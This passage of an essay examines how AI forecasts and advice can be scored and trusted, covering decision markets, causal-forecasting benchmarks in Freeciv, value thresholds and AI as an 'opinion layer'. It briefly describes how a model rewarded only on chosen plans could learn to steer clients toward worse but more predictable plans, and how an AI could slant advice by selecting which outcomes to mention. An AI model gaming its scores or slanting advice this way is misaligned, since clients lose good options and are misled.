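Another approach is to check how accurate past long-range forecasts were. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The results, published in 2023, showed that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy declined faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. Short-range skill is therefore some guide to how far ahead people can forecast on a subject. But there have been many border changes and no human extinctions, so the evidence is much weaker for the largest risks.

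In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

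Some of the tournament's questions had resolved by 2025, and the institute checked whether forecasters' accuracy on them was related to how worried they were about extinction. It found no clear relation, and the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an 8.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters a 2.3 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

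The Olympiad result favours the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but someone can expect fast progress and still think extinction very unlikely. Where the two camps made similar forecasts for 2025, the outcomes couldn't favour either. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives the superforecasters' estimates little weight, partly because they predate ChatGPT and the superforecasters had proved their skill on near-term political questions. These are fair reasons to distrust the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, but they don't show that the experts' 3 percent is more accurate.

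In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts, alongside ordinary scoring where outcomes are available. They argue that the work would be worth doing even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

### Forecasting a moral question

The claim that sanctions on North Korea are justified isn't a forecast, because it doesn't describe an event. A tester could instead ask what most people will believe in 2100, but the question would then be about opinion. *Surprising Popularity* suggests that its method could be applied to the morality of abortion. The method would select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, but a mistaken moral view can meet that criterion, as can the belief that the Earth is flat.

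The most promising event is the verdict of a wise panel after long deliberation, which is close to what Gooen proposes for strategic questions. Suppose a forecaster has a credence m that the sanctions are justified, and thinks the panel has a chance r of reaching the correct verdict, whichever it is. She should then give the verdict "justified" a probability of

m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

If she is 90 percent sure that the sanctions are justified and thinks the panel is right 80 percent of the time, she should forecast 74 percent. If she thinks the panel has a bias that makes it right only 30 percent of the time, she should forecast 34 percent, although her moral view is the same. Someone who sees only the 34 percent forecast cannot tell whether she doubts the sanctions or the panel. A tester also cannot work out how often the panel is right from its record, because that would require knowing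 the correct answers.

A panel's verdict on a moral question can be far from the truth. In 1700, a forecaster who thought slavery was wrong would probably have scored best by predicting that a panel of eminent Europeans would permit it. One reply is that the panel should consist of ideal judges, with full information and no prejudice. Some philosophers hold that moral truth is whatever such judges would agree on, so predicting their verdict correctly would mean being right about the moral question. But nobody can convene such a panel, so forecasts can't be scored against its verdict.

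Predicting a real panel's judgment is still useful when people want to know that judgment. A legislature might ask an AI system how the country's citizens would judge the sanctions after hearing evidence for a month, then test the system by convening a few hundred of them. A good score would show that the system can predict what those citizens would conclude, but the legislature would still have to decide whether they were right.

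## Predicting the consequences of a choice

To judge the sanctions, those citizens would need to know what the sanctions would do and what would happen without them. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but an adviser has to forecast what would happen under each option, even though the client will take only one.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if another event occurs. A *causal forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if someone makes a particular choice, with everything that came before the choice held fixed. Alexander shows how easily people confuse the two. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes even if voting for Democrats doesn't hurt the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president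 would help the Democrats win and would then continue.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the economy is bad on election day. The Democrats have an 80 percent chance of winning if it is and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70 percent if the economy was bad on election day and 20 percent if it wasn't.

| Forecast | Chance that the economy was already bad | Chance that it is bad in 2027 |
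|---|---|---|
| Conditional on a Democratic win | 57% | 49% |
| Conditional on a Republican win | 18% | 29% |
| Causal, for either party | 40% | 40% |

The conditional forecasts differ by 20 percentage points, although the election has no effect on the economy at all. If z stands for the state of the economy on election day, the two kinds of forecast are:

conditional: P(bad | Democrats win) = Σ P(z | Democrats win) × P(bad | Democrats win, z)

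causal: P(bad | do(Democrats win)) = Σ P(z) × P(bad | Democrats win, z)

The word "do" marks something that a person brings about rather than observes. The formulas differ only in how they weight the possible states of the economy. Only the conditional forecast treats the Democrats' victory as evidence that the economy was already bad.

An investor who hears that the Democrats have won should use the conditional forecast of 49 percent, because the news is evidence about the economy, but a voter deciding whom to support needs the causal forecast. FutureSearch sells both kinds. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises customers to use the conditional feature to ask what follows if the world turns out a certain way. A separate feature forecasts the outcome of each alternative when customers control the choice, such as how much to fund a project.

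Prediction markets can't pay out on a causal claim, such as how an election result will affect the economy, because traders can see only who won and how the economy did. Astral Codex Ten points out that anyone can ask an AI system for the causal forecast instead, but there is no fully reliable way to grade the answer.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In the example, a system would make separate forecasts for a bad and a good economy on election day and find that the winning party made no difference in either case. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast, but an AI system could do it with modest resources.

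The method can still fail if the system overlooks something that affects both the vote and the economy, or if it holds fixed something that the election itself changes. For example, if the Democrats would hurt the economy by raising taxes, comparing only cases with the same tax rate would hide the damage. Alexander writes that at least one company tries something like this method, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

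### When only the chosen option gets a score

Suppose a client must choose between two plans, and her adviser knows that plan X succeeds 60 percent of the time and plan Y 10 percent. She asks the adviser for each plan's chance of success and takes the plan with the higher forecast. Later she gives the adviser a Brier score, but only for the plan she took, since she never finds out how the other would have gone.

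| Adviser | Forecast for X | Forecast for Y | Plan taken | Adviser's expected Brier score | Client's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 10% | X | 0.24 | 60% |
| Dishonest | 5% | 10% | Y | 0.09 | 10% |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser scores better by steering the client to the worse plan. His forecast for Y is perfectly calibrated, and nobody tests his lie about X. The Brier score is proper, but this rewards honesty about a plan only once the client is sure to take it. Before that, he gains by steering her toward whichever plan has the more predictable outcome, even if that outcome is almost certain failure.

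An AI system could do this without intending to. If a developer rewarded a model for low error scores on the plans that clients chose, training would favour any answers that lowered those scores, including ones that put clients off good but uncertain plans.

Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts, and trades on the other options are cancelled. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecasts put the chance of making a profit at two in three for solar and two in five for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one in three.

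If she reports this honestly, the company picks wind. She earns nothing, because the market pays traders for improving a forecast and she left the one for wind unchanged. If she claims instead that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she considers the worse option, and she can expect a reward of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that changing the scoring rule cannot fully solve this. If the client chooses by applying a fixed rule to the forecasts, such as always taking the plan with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the adviser's single best policy. A forecast for a plan the client is certain to reject can't affect the score, so the adviser has no reason to get it right.

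Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty in the way an ordinary proper score does only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. They also show how to do the scoring:

adjusted score = ordinary score / probability of choosing the option that was taken

Suppose the client draws lots, so that she takes the plan with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other plan 10 percent of the time. The honest adviser now expects

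0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

The dishonest adviser's forecast of 5 percent for X has an expected Brier score of about 0.54, so he expects

0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.54 / 0.1) = 0.63

The probabilities cancel, so on average each forecast counts as if the client had tested both plans. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if each one might be graded, and if the questions less likely to be graded count for more when they are.

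The lottery has to be real, so the client must sometimes take a plan she believes is worse. In the example, this lowers her overall chance of success from 60 to 55 percent. If she takes the worse plan only 1 percent of the time, she loses half a percentage point, but she then has to multiply the score by 100 whenever that plan comes up. The scores then vary so much that she would need a very large number of decisions to learn anything from them.

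For many decisions, even a small chance of choosing at random is unacceptable. A surgeon can't give one patient in a hundred the worse operation to keep a forecaster honest, and a government can't draw lots over whether to go to war. A client who has heard that plan X is far better than plan Y will also be tempted to ignore a draw that picks Y. If the adviser expects her to ignore it, he has little reason to be honest about Y.

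Drawing lots does little harm when the options are close. If one project has a 52 percent chance of success and another has a 50 percent chance, choosing the second 10 percent of the time lowers the average chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points. A foundation that funds hundreds of similar projects could draw lots for the near ties and score its adviser on those, although an adviser who knew this could avoid being tested by exaggerating the differences.

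The client could also ask only for a recommendation and pay the adviser if the plan succeeds. An adviser who gets one point for a success expects 0.6 points from recommending X and 0.1 from recommending Y, so he recommends X. Chen and colleagues show that such payments work without a lottery for many clients, including any who want only the highest expected value. But the client doesn't learn that X fails four times in ten, which she would need to know to prepare for failure. A record of successful recommendations also depends on how hard the clients' problems were and who decided what counts as success.

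### Replaying a saved game

Alexander reports that in about late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. He gives no figures. Models have improved a lot since then, but the experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and expected further improvement to be gradual.

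Causal forecasts are harder to test because a tester needs to see what happens both with and without the choice. The institute does this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. IARPA proposed a similar test for human forecasters in 2017.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had computer players run each game to turn 60, then gave language models a written report on the state of the world and asked them about turns 90 to 270. In a pilot, they edited the saved game by switching one civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change. Average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for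 the gold.

Forecasts can improve in this way and still be bad. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the unaltered game and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition with no content, but 0.360 when the condition was the new government. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But a forecaster who always said 50 percent would have scored 0.25, better than the model did with the new government. The researchers also compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game, so luck affected the results.

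A larger version of the benchmark reduces the role of luck. In the November version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved world 1,000 times to get a close estimate of every event's true probability, q. They could then score a forecast f by (f − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster can avoid. They tested 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

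The Freeciv questions in this version test conditional forecasts, not causal ones. After a model made a forecast, the researchers revealed something that had happened between turns 61 and 90, such as a civilization losing three cities, and asked again. When the news should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change, and on average their revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

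The revised forecasts averaged a score of 0.119, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points. No model beat the 0.064 scored by a baseline that ignored the news and used the frequency of similar events in other games. A forecaster who ignored the news but knew each event's overall probability would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the events' overall probabilities, not from mishandling the news.

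The models did much better on interventions in a simulated epidemic. The researchers described the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many more would be infected by day 40 or day 60. They added that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90 percent of the population would receive a vaccine that cut the risk of infection from each exposure by 95 percent. The 23 models that answered every question all beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about 0.70 on a standardised scale, compared with 2.86 for that forecast. They were least accurate when only a quarter of the people got the vaccine, when the size of the effect is hardest to work out.

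A forecast that ignores such a powerful vaccine is a low standard to beat, and the test used only four outbreaks. On the same outbreaks without a vaccine, just seven of the 24 models beat textbook equations for the spread of disease, which used only information from the report.

### Good forecasts and good advice

A separate benchmark tests causal forecasts in Freeciv more thoroughly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built 475 worlds and made eleven kinds of edits, such as giving a civilization more research points or changing its attitude toward a rival. They compared each edited game with an unedited control and added placebo edits that should make almost no difference. Each model forecast the game with and without the edit, and the researchers compared the predicted effect with the real one:

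capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit gives a civilization two extra cities and the model predicts five, the model scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance in the main setting, but all eleven had negative capture scores, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. A negative score means that the model's forecasts were less accurate than assuming no effect. The models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits, so they seem to overreact to being told that something has changed. An adviser with this fault would exaggerate what a client's choices could achieve.

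Chance differences between the two versions of a game limit even a perfect forecaster to a capture score of about 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored −0.60, while a system built on Sol, with a manual on how the game works, reached 0.13. Much of Sol's error therefore comes from not knowing the game's rules and patterns rather than from unpredictable events. Sol also predicted effects better when it wrote a small simulation of the game and ran it 50 times.

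Li and colleagues also tested whether better forecasters give better advice. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next always played the game, and four models, one of them Flash-Next itself, advised the player on its plans at the same decision points in 36 worlds. The researchers measured how much the advice changed the player's score over the next 20 turns, compared with letting the player review its own plan. The percentages below show how far each adviser got from the benchmark's floor to its estimated ceiling:

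| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting effects of edits | Change in player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at ordinary forecasts but gave the worst advice. Sol gave the most useful advice despite being the worst at predicting the effects of edits, so neither skill was a reliable guide to the quality of advice. Only the ranking by accuracy on hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is, matched the ranking by advisers' results. With four advisers, any one ranking would match by chance one time in 24, so this match is only weak evidence.

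Good advice depended on judging the opponent's intentions and what the player would give up by taking a precaution at that moment. In one game, the player had treated a possible loss of cities as certain. Opus corrected this and told it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against a possible attack. The taxes slowed the player's research, and the attack never came.

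### From simulated worlds to real ones

Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. If so, simulations can measure those gaps even though they can't measure real-world accuracy.

There is some evidence that simulated results carry over to other forecasting benchmarks, but this may reflect models' general capability. Models' rankings across the November tests correlate with their rankings on Metaculus' FutureEval (0.90), Prophet Arena (0.86) and, more weakly, ForecastBench (0.37). More capable models tend to do better on every test, and once Lee and colleagues controlled for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

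Forecasters also set their 75th-percentile estimates too low in both settings. Outcomes should exceed these estimates about a quarter of the time, but they did so 56 percent of the time in Freeciv, 150 turns ahead, and 82 percent of the time in historical US measles data, 20 weeks ahead. But the measles data and the three leaderboards test predictions of what will happen, so they can't show that skill at predicting the effects of choices carries over.

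There are good reasons to doubt that a model's performance in Freeciv carries over to real policy. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players don't adapt as people would. An edit to a saved game also takes effect exactly as described, whereas officials may weaken a real policy or enforce it badly. Models may be better at causal forecasts about the real world than about Freeciv, since they have been trained on so much research on taxes and vaccines. A good score in the game is therefore not enough to justify trusting a model's advice on policy, though a poor score is a reason to check for the same fault elsewhere.

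Randomised experiments would provide more direct evidence. Suppose a health service sends reminders to half of its patients, chosen by lot, and a forecaster predicts the vaccination rate in each half beforehand. Because the choice is random, the difference between the halves can't be due to which patients would have received a reminder anyway. The service also sees the results of both options, in different people, so it can score both forecasts. Bansal and colleagues' machine learning tests were experiments of this general kind, since someone made each change to a program and measured the result. Claude Opus 5.5 did fairly well on them.

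Natural experiments can help test predictions about some choices that nobody would make at random. A candidate who wins by a few votes has won almost by chance, so comparing cities that a party barely won with cities it barely lost removes most of the bias in Alexander's example. A tester could ask an AI system to predict the result of such a comparison before anyone has the data. The result might take years to arrive and would describe closely divided cities, not the whole country.

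Nobody can run an experiment to measure how sanctions affect North Korea, because governments won't impose sanctions at random and there is no identical country to compare it with. An official could still check an AI adviser's forecasts of smaller effects that someone will measure, such as how much a new inspection rule reduces smuggling at the ports where a government tries it first. A good record on those forecasts would be some reason to listen to the adviser about sanctions, but a stronger reason to listen to it about the next inspection rule.

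## Separating predictions from value tradeoffs

Even with a perfect forecast of how much an inspection rule would reduce smuggling, the official would have to decide whether the reduction is worth the delay and expense. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a harm, but how bad each possible mistake would be depends on what people value and what they stand to lose.

### The decision threshold

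Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a harm that would cost L. If the chance of the harm is p, someone who takes the precaution loses C for certain, and someone who doesn't take it expects to lose p × L. The precaution is better on average when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

The decision threshold is C / L, where C is the cost of searching a ship and L is the loss from missing a shipment of missile parts. If C is 5 and L is 100, the official should search every ship with more than a 5 percent chance of carrying the parts.

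People with the same forecast can rightly choose differently. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) mentions prostate cancer screening, where a missed case may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Suppose two men each have a 10 percent chance of dying of the cancer, and treatment would certainly save them but certainly cause this side effect. One man considers the side effect 5 percent as bad as death, so he should accept treatment if his risk of dying is above 5 percent, which it is. The other considers it 20 percent as bad and should decline. A better forecast would bring them to the same choice only if it moved the probability below 5 percent or above 20.

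### The values inside a score

The Brier score implicitly contains a particular set of such weights. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability f and many clients act on it, each with a different threshold t. We can compare the clients by scaling their losses so that a needless precaution counts as t and a missed harm as 1 − t. A client with a threshold of 20 percent, for example, considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm.

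If the harm happens, every client whose threshold was above f took no precaution and loses 1 − t. If it doesn't happen, every client whose threshold was below f took a needless precaution and loses t. When all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average loss is

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − f)² / 2 if the harm happens

∫ from 0 to f of t dt = f² / 2 if it doesn't

The Brier score is exactly twice this average. M. J. Schervish proved a general result of this kind in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Levinstein explains in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) that, by this result, practically every proper score is an average of decision losses, and that scores differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent, so it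 suits people who expect to make important decisions about very likely or very unlikely events.

Levinstein gives the example of someone buying fire insurance. The buyer cares a lot whether the chance of a fire is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, so in that range the log score matches her concerns better than the Brier score does. But she doesn't care whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, and the log score still gives weight to that difference.

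A forecaster can get the better overall score and still be the worse adviser for a particular client. Suppose 20 of 100 ships carry missile parts, and two forecasters, Fay and Greg, estimate the probability that each ship is carrying them. Fay is good at spotting obvious smugglers, while Greg is good at recognising ships that are certainly innocent. An official searches every ship given a probability above 5 percent.

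| | Fay | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | 85% for 20 ships, of which 17 are smuggling | 40% for 50 ships, of which 20 are smuggling |
| Lower forecast | 4% for 80 ships, of which 3 are smuggling | 0% for 50 ships, of which none are smuggling |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| Log score | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cost of searches | 100 | 250 |
| Cost of missed shipments | 300 | 0 |

Lower numbers are better in every row of scores and costs. Fay scores much better than Greg on both measures, and both forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated. But the official loses 400 if she relies on Fay and only 250 if she relies on Greg. Greg is the better adviser for anyone with a threshold below 10 percent, and Fay is better for thresholds between 10 and 85 percent.

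Medical researchers have made a similar complaint about the Brier score. In 2017, Assel and colleagues objected that it counts thresholds no doctor would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages losses only over a chosen range of thresholds. If the range runs from 5 to 10 percent, Greg scores better than Fay. Choosing the range is partly a value judgment, but other people can at least see the choice and object to it.

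Counting how often a forecaster is right also involves a value judgment, because it treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The Good Judgment Project did this when it counted forecasts on the right side of 50/50, and the practice is common in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They point out that using accuracy for prostate cancer would amount to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

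### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which were supposed to flatten on impact. They argued that the old bullets too often left a person able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

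Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, describes how the researchers Hammond and Adelman helped settle the dispute. Each side had chosen a bullet and then turned to ballistics experts for support. As a result, policymakers were arguing about ballistics, which they knew little about, and the experts were in effect arguing about policy.

Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do or avoid. The answers came down to three probabilities: that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, that the bullet would cause serious injury, and that it would harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three points, and a formula combined their ratings with the policymakers' priorities:

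value of a bullet = w₁ × stopping power − w₂ × risk of serious injury − w₃ × risk to bystanders

The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested making them equal. The bullet that scored highest under the formula had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

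The experts' ratings settled much of the dispute. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping power and harm. People could rule out the inferior ones without agreeing on any weights. The winning bullet also improved on the old one in every respect, so nobody had to accept a loss on one aim to gain on another. Disputes are much harder to settle when no such option exists. For example, sanctions that lower the risk of war but impoverish ordinary people require a tradeoff, however good the forecasts are.

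Equal weights in effect favored avoiding harm over stopping power. The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly, since both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrated. Counting them separately gave avoiding harm about two thirds of the total weight. Suppose one bullet scores 80 for stopping power and 50 on each of the two safety measures, while another scores 55 for stopping power and 65 on each safety measure. With three equal weights, the second bullet wins by 62 to 60. If the policymakers had treated safety as a single aim, the first would have won by 65 to 60. The choice of which aims to list separately can therefore decide the result, even if nobody discusses the weights.

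Even so, the method made the disagreement smaller and easier to see. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a 1992 article, argues more generally that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes organising a whole government this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and check it after the fact. Speculators would bet in decision markets on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a policy would become law if the market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson suggests that the measure could start from GDP and add factors such as health, leisure, inequality and the environment. He intends the system to be ideologically neutral, so it could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on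 what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it. His longer article, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through thirty-three design issues.

Under this system, much of the political debate would shift to how welfare is defined. Suppose everyone agrees that a policy would raise GDP by 2 percent and reduce leisure by 3 percent. If a percentage point of leisure counts half as much as one of GDP, the policy raises welfare by 0.5 points and becomes law. If they count equally, it lowers welfare by 1 point and fails. Opponents of the policy would therefore have good reason to fight over the weight given to leisure, just as they now fight over the policy. Hanson's division of labour still has an advantage, because the representatives would have to apply the same weight to every other policy.

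It also assumes that people can say what they want before they know what is on offer, which may take a lot of thought. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) include this thought in a model of decision-making and call it "judgment". In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on what happens. She uses prediction to learn how likely each outcome is, and judgment to work out what each would be worth to her.

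If the safe action pays S and the risky one pays R when things go well and r when they go badly, she should take the risk when

p > (S − r) / (R − r)

where p is the chance that things go well. Suppose the safe action pays 0 and success would pay 10. If failure would cost her 10, she needs a 50 percent chance of success, but if it would cost 40, she needs 80 percent. A forecast of 60 percent can't tell her what to do until she has worked out how bad failure would be.

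Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, meaning that improving one makes the other more valuable. Working out how bad an outcome would be is more useful to someone who can tell when it is coming. If they are right, cheap and accurate AI forecasts should usually increase the value of careful thought about aims. In their model, a decision-maker has to think about each possible outcome, and complex decisions have a great many. People who say that all judgment except core values is prediction could count this thinking as part of "core values", but the phrase suggests a settled list that a person can look up.

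### Whether values stay out of the probability

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't leave value judgments to other people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

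Three years later, another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people apply their own thresholds. A scientist who simply declared a batch of vaccine safe would serve people badly, because they might use it for different purposes. A 1 percent chance of contamination could be too high for children but acceptable for animals. Forecasters in tournaments follow Jeffrey's advice when they report a probability and leave the decision to someone else.

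Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 1 percent, he argued, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 1 percent, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that stating a credence is different from accepting a further claim about it. That seems right, but a forecaster also makes many assumptions to reach her credence, and Rudner's argument applies to those.

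Suppose a forecaster uses the records of 100 past searches to estimate how often ships carry missile parts. Four searches found missile parts, and six found metal tubes that might have been missile parts or plumbing. The rate is 4 percent if she counts the tubes as plumbing and 10 percent if she counts them as missile parts. The official's threshold is 5 percent, so the classification determines whether the official searches a typical ship. A forecaster who fears missing a weapon more than delaying a cargo may well choose the higher figure.

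Jeffrey could tell her to give each doubtful case a probability too. If she thinks each set of tubes had an even chance of being missile parts, the rate is 7 percent. This removes one value judgment, but nobody can do the same for every measurement, translation and report she relies on. She also has to decide when to stop checking, and it makes sense to check longer when a mistake would be worse.

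Scoring reduces the problem, but only for questions that resolve. A forecaster who counts every doubtful case as a weapon will give forecasts that are too high, and a long enough record will show this. Anyone can then correct her numbers, or she can learn to leave her caution out of them. No such record exists for forecasts of human extinction by 2100, so nobody can measure any caution or optimism in those estimates.

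Values can also enter through the wording of the question. Whether sanctions on North Korea will "succeed" depends on whether success means fewer missile launches, a treaty or a new government. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that sanctions will cause any rise in child malnutrition and a 5 percent chance that they will cause famine. Both forecasts may be well calibrated, but a newspaper that reports either one as "the chance that sanctions cause harm" has decided how much suffering counts as harm, and readers may not notice.

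### Forecasts in place of AI opinions

Alexander proposes in Astral Codex Ten that forecasting become the "opinion layer" of AI. When people ask today's chatbots about controversial subjects, he writes, the chatbots at best reply that an AI has no opinion and at worst repeat the user's own opinion. He thinks this is mostly good, because people don't want software to preach at them, but it also means that AI can't help with the questions where better thinking might matter most. If nobody plans how AI should come to have opinions, he expects it to end up with those of the companies that build it, the governments that regulate it or the crowds that can punish a company for unpopular answers.

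He argues that forecasting is in a "fertile middle ground between opinion and fact". Developers could certify a method because it predicts best on a benchmark, then let the AI state whatever the method implies. If someone asked how to vote, the AI would describe what the country might look like under a Vance administration and under a Newsom one, then discuss which the voter would prefer, rather than naming a candidate. If someone asked whether to marry her partner, the AI might tell her that, based on the messages she has let it read, there is an 85 percent chance of divorce within five years.

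This would be better than a chatbot that repeats the user's views, since other people could check its forecasts on similar questions. It should work best where people share an aim. Alexander suggests that it might be decisive if one candidate would probably cause a recession and the other a boom. But he also imagines one person's AI predicting that Vance will be a great president while another's predicts that he will be terrible. He hopes that such disagreements will be rare because good forecasters should converge, and that prediction markets can settle the rest. But two systems could agree on every consequence of a Vance presidency and still disagree about whether he was great, and a market could settle that only if someone first chose a definition of greatness.

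A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose which outcomes the AI forecasts. Suppose the chance of a recession is 25 percent if candidate A wins and 35 percent if candidate B does, while the chance that a million people lose their health insurance is 50 percent under A and 20 percent under B. An AI could make A look better by mentioning only the recession, or B look better by mentioning only health insurance, and have a perfect forecasting score either way. If a company or a government chose the outcomes, it would regain much of the influence that Alexander wants to keep from it.

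The Denver method suggests letting the voter name the outcomes she cares about before she sees any forecasts. She may not know what a president can affect, so she would probably need suggestions, which could come from a list that members of rival parties had agreed on. An AI could also show her the outcomes on which the candidates differ most. But to rank them, it would have to make another value judgment, such as whether ten percentage points of recession risk matter more than one point of war risk.

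The marriage forecast leaves out even more, including whether the marriage would be happy while it lasted and how the woman's life would go if she turned her partner down. Most people would hesitate at an 85 percent chance of divorce anyway, but at 30 percent, whether she should marry would depend almost entirely on how she compares a failed marriage with never having tried, which the AI can't learn from the divorce rate.

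### Looking for hidden weights in advice

An AI's forecast can also depend on whether the user asks about success or failure. If the woman asked for the chance that her marriage would last five years and, in a separate conversation, for the chance that it wouldn't, the two answers should add up to 100 percent. Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models in this way on 60 scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam, and gave each model a score:

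skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen of the models had a positive skew and were classed as optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew and were classed as pessimistic.

Those labels are misleading, because the formula is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives a startup a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 45 percent chance of failing scores +15, and so does one that gives it 45 and 70. A model that greatly exaggerates the chance of success but stays consistent, with 90 and 10, scores 0. A positive skew therefore shows that a model tends to give too much probability to whichever outcome it is asked about, rather than that it is optimistic.

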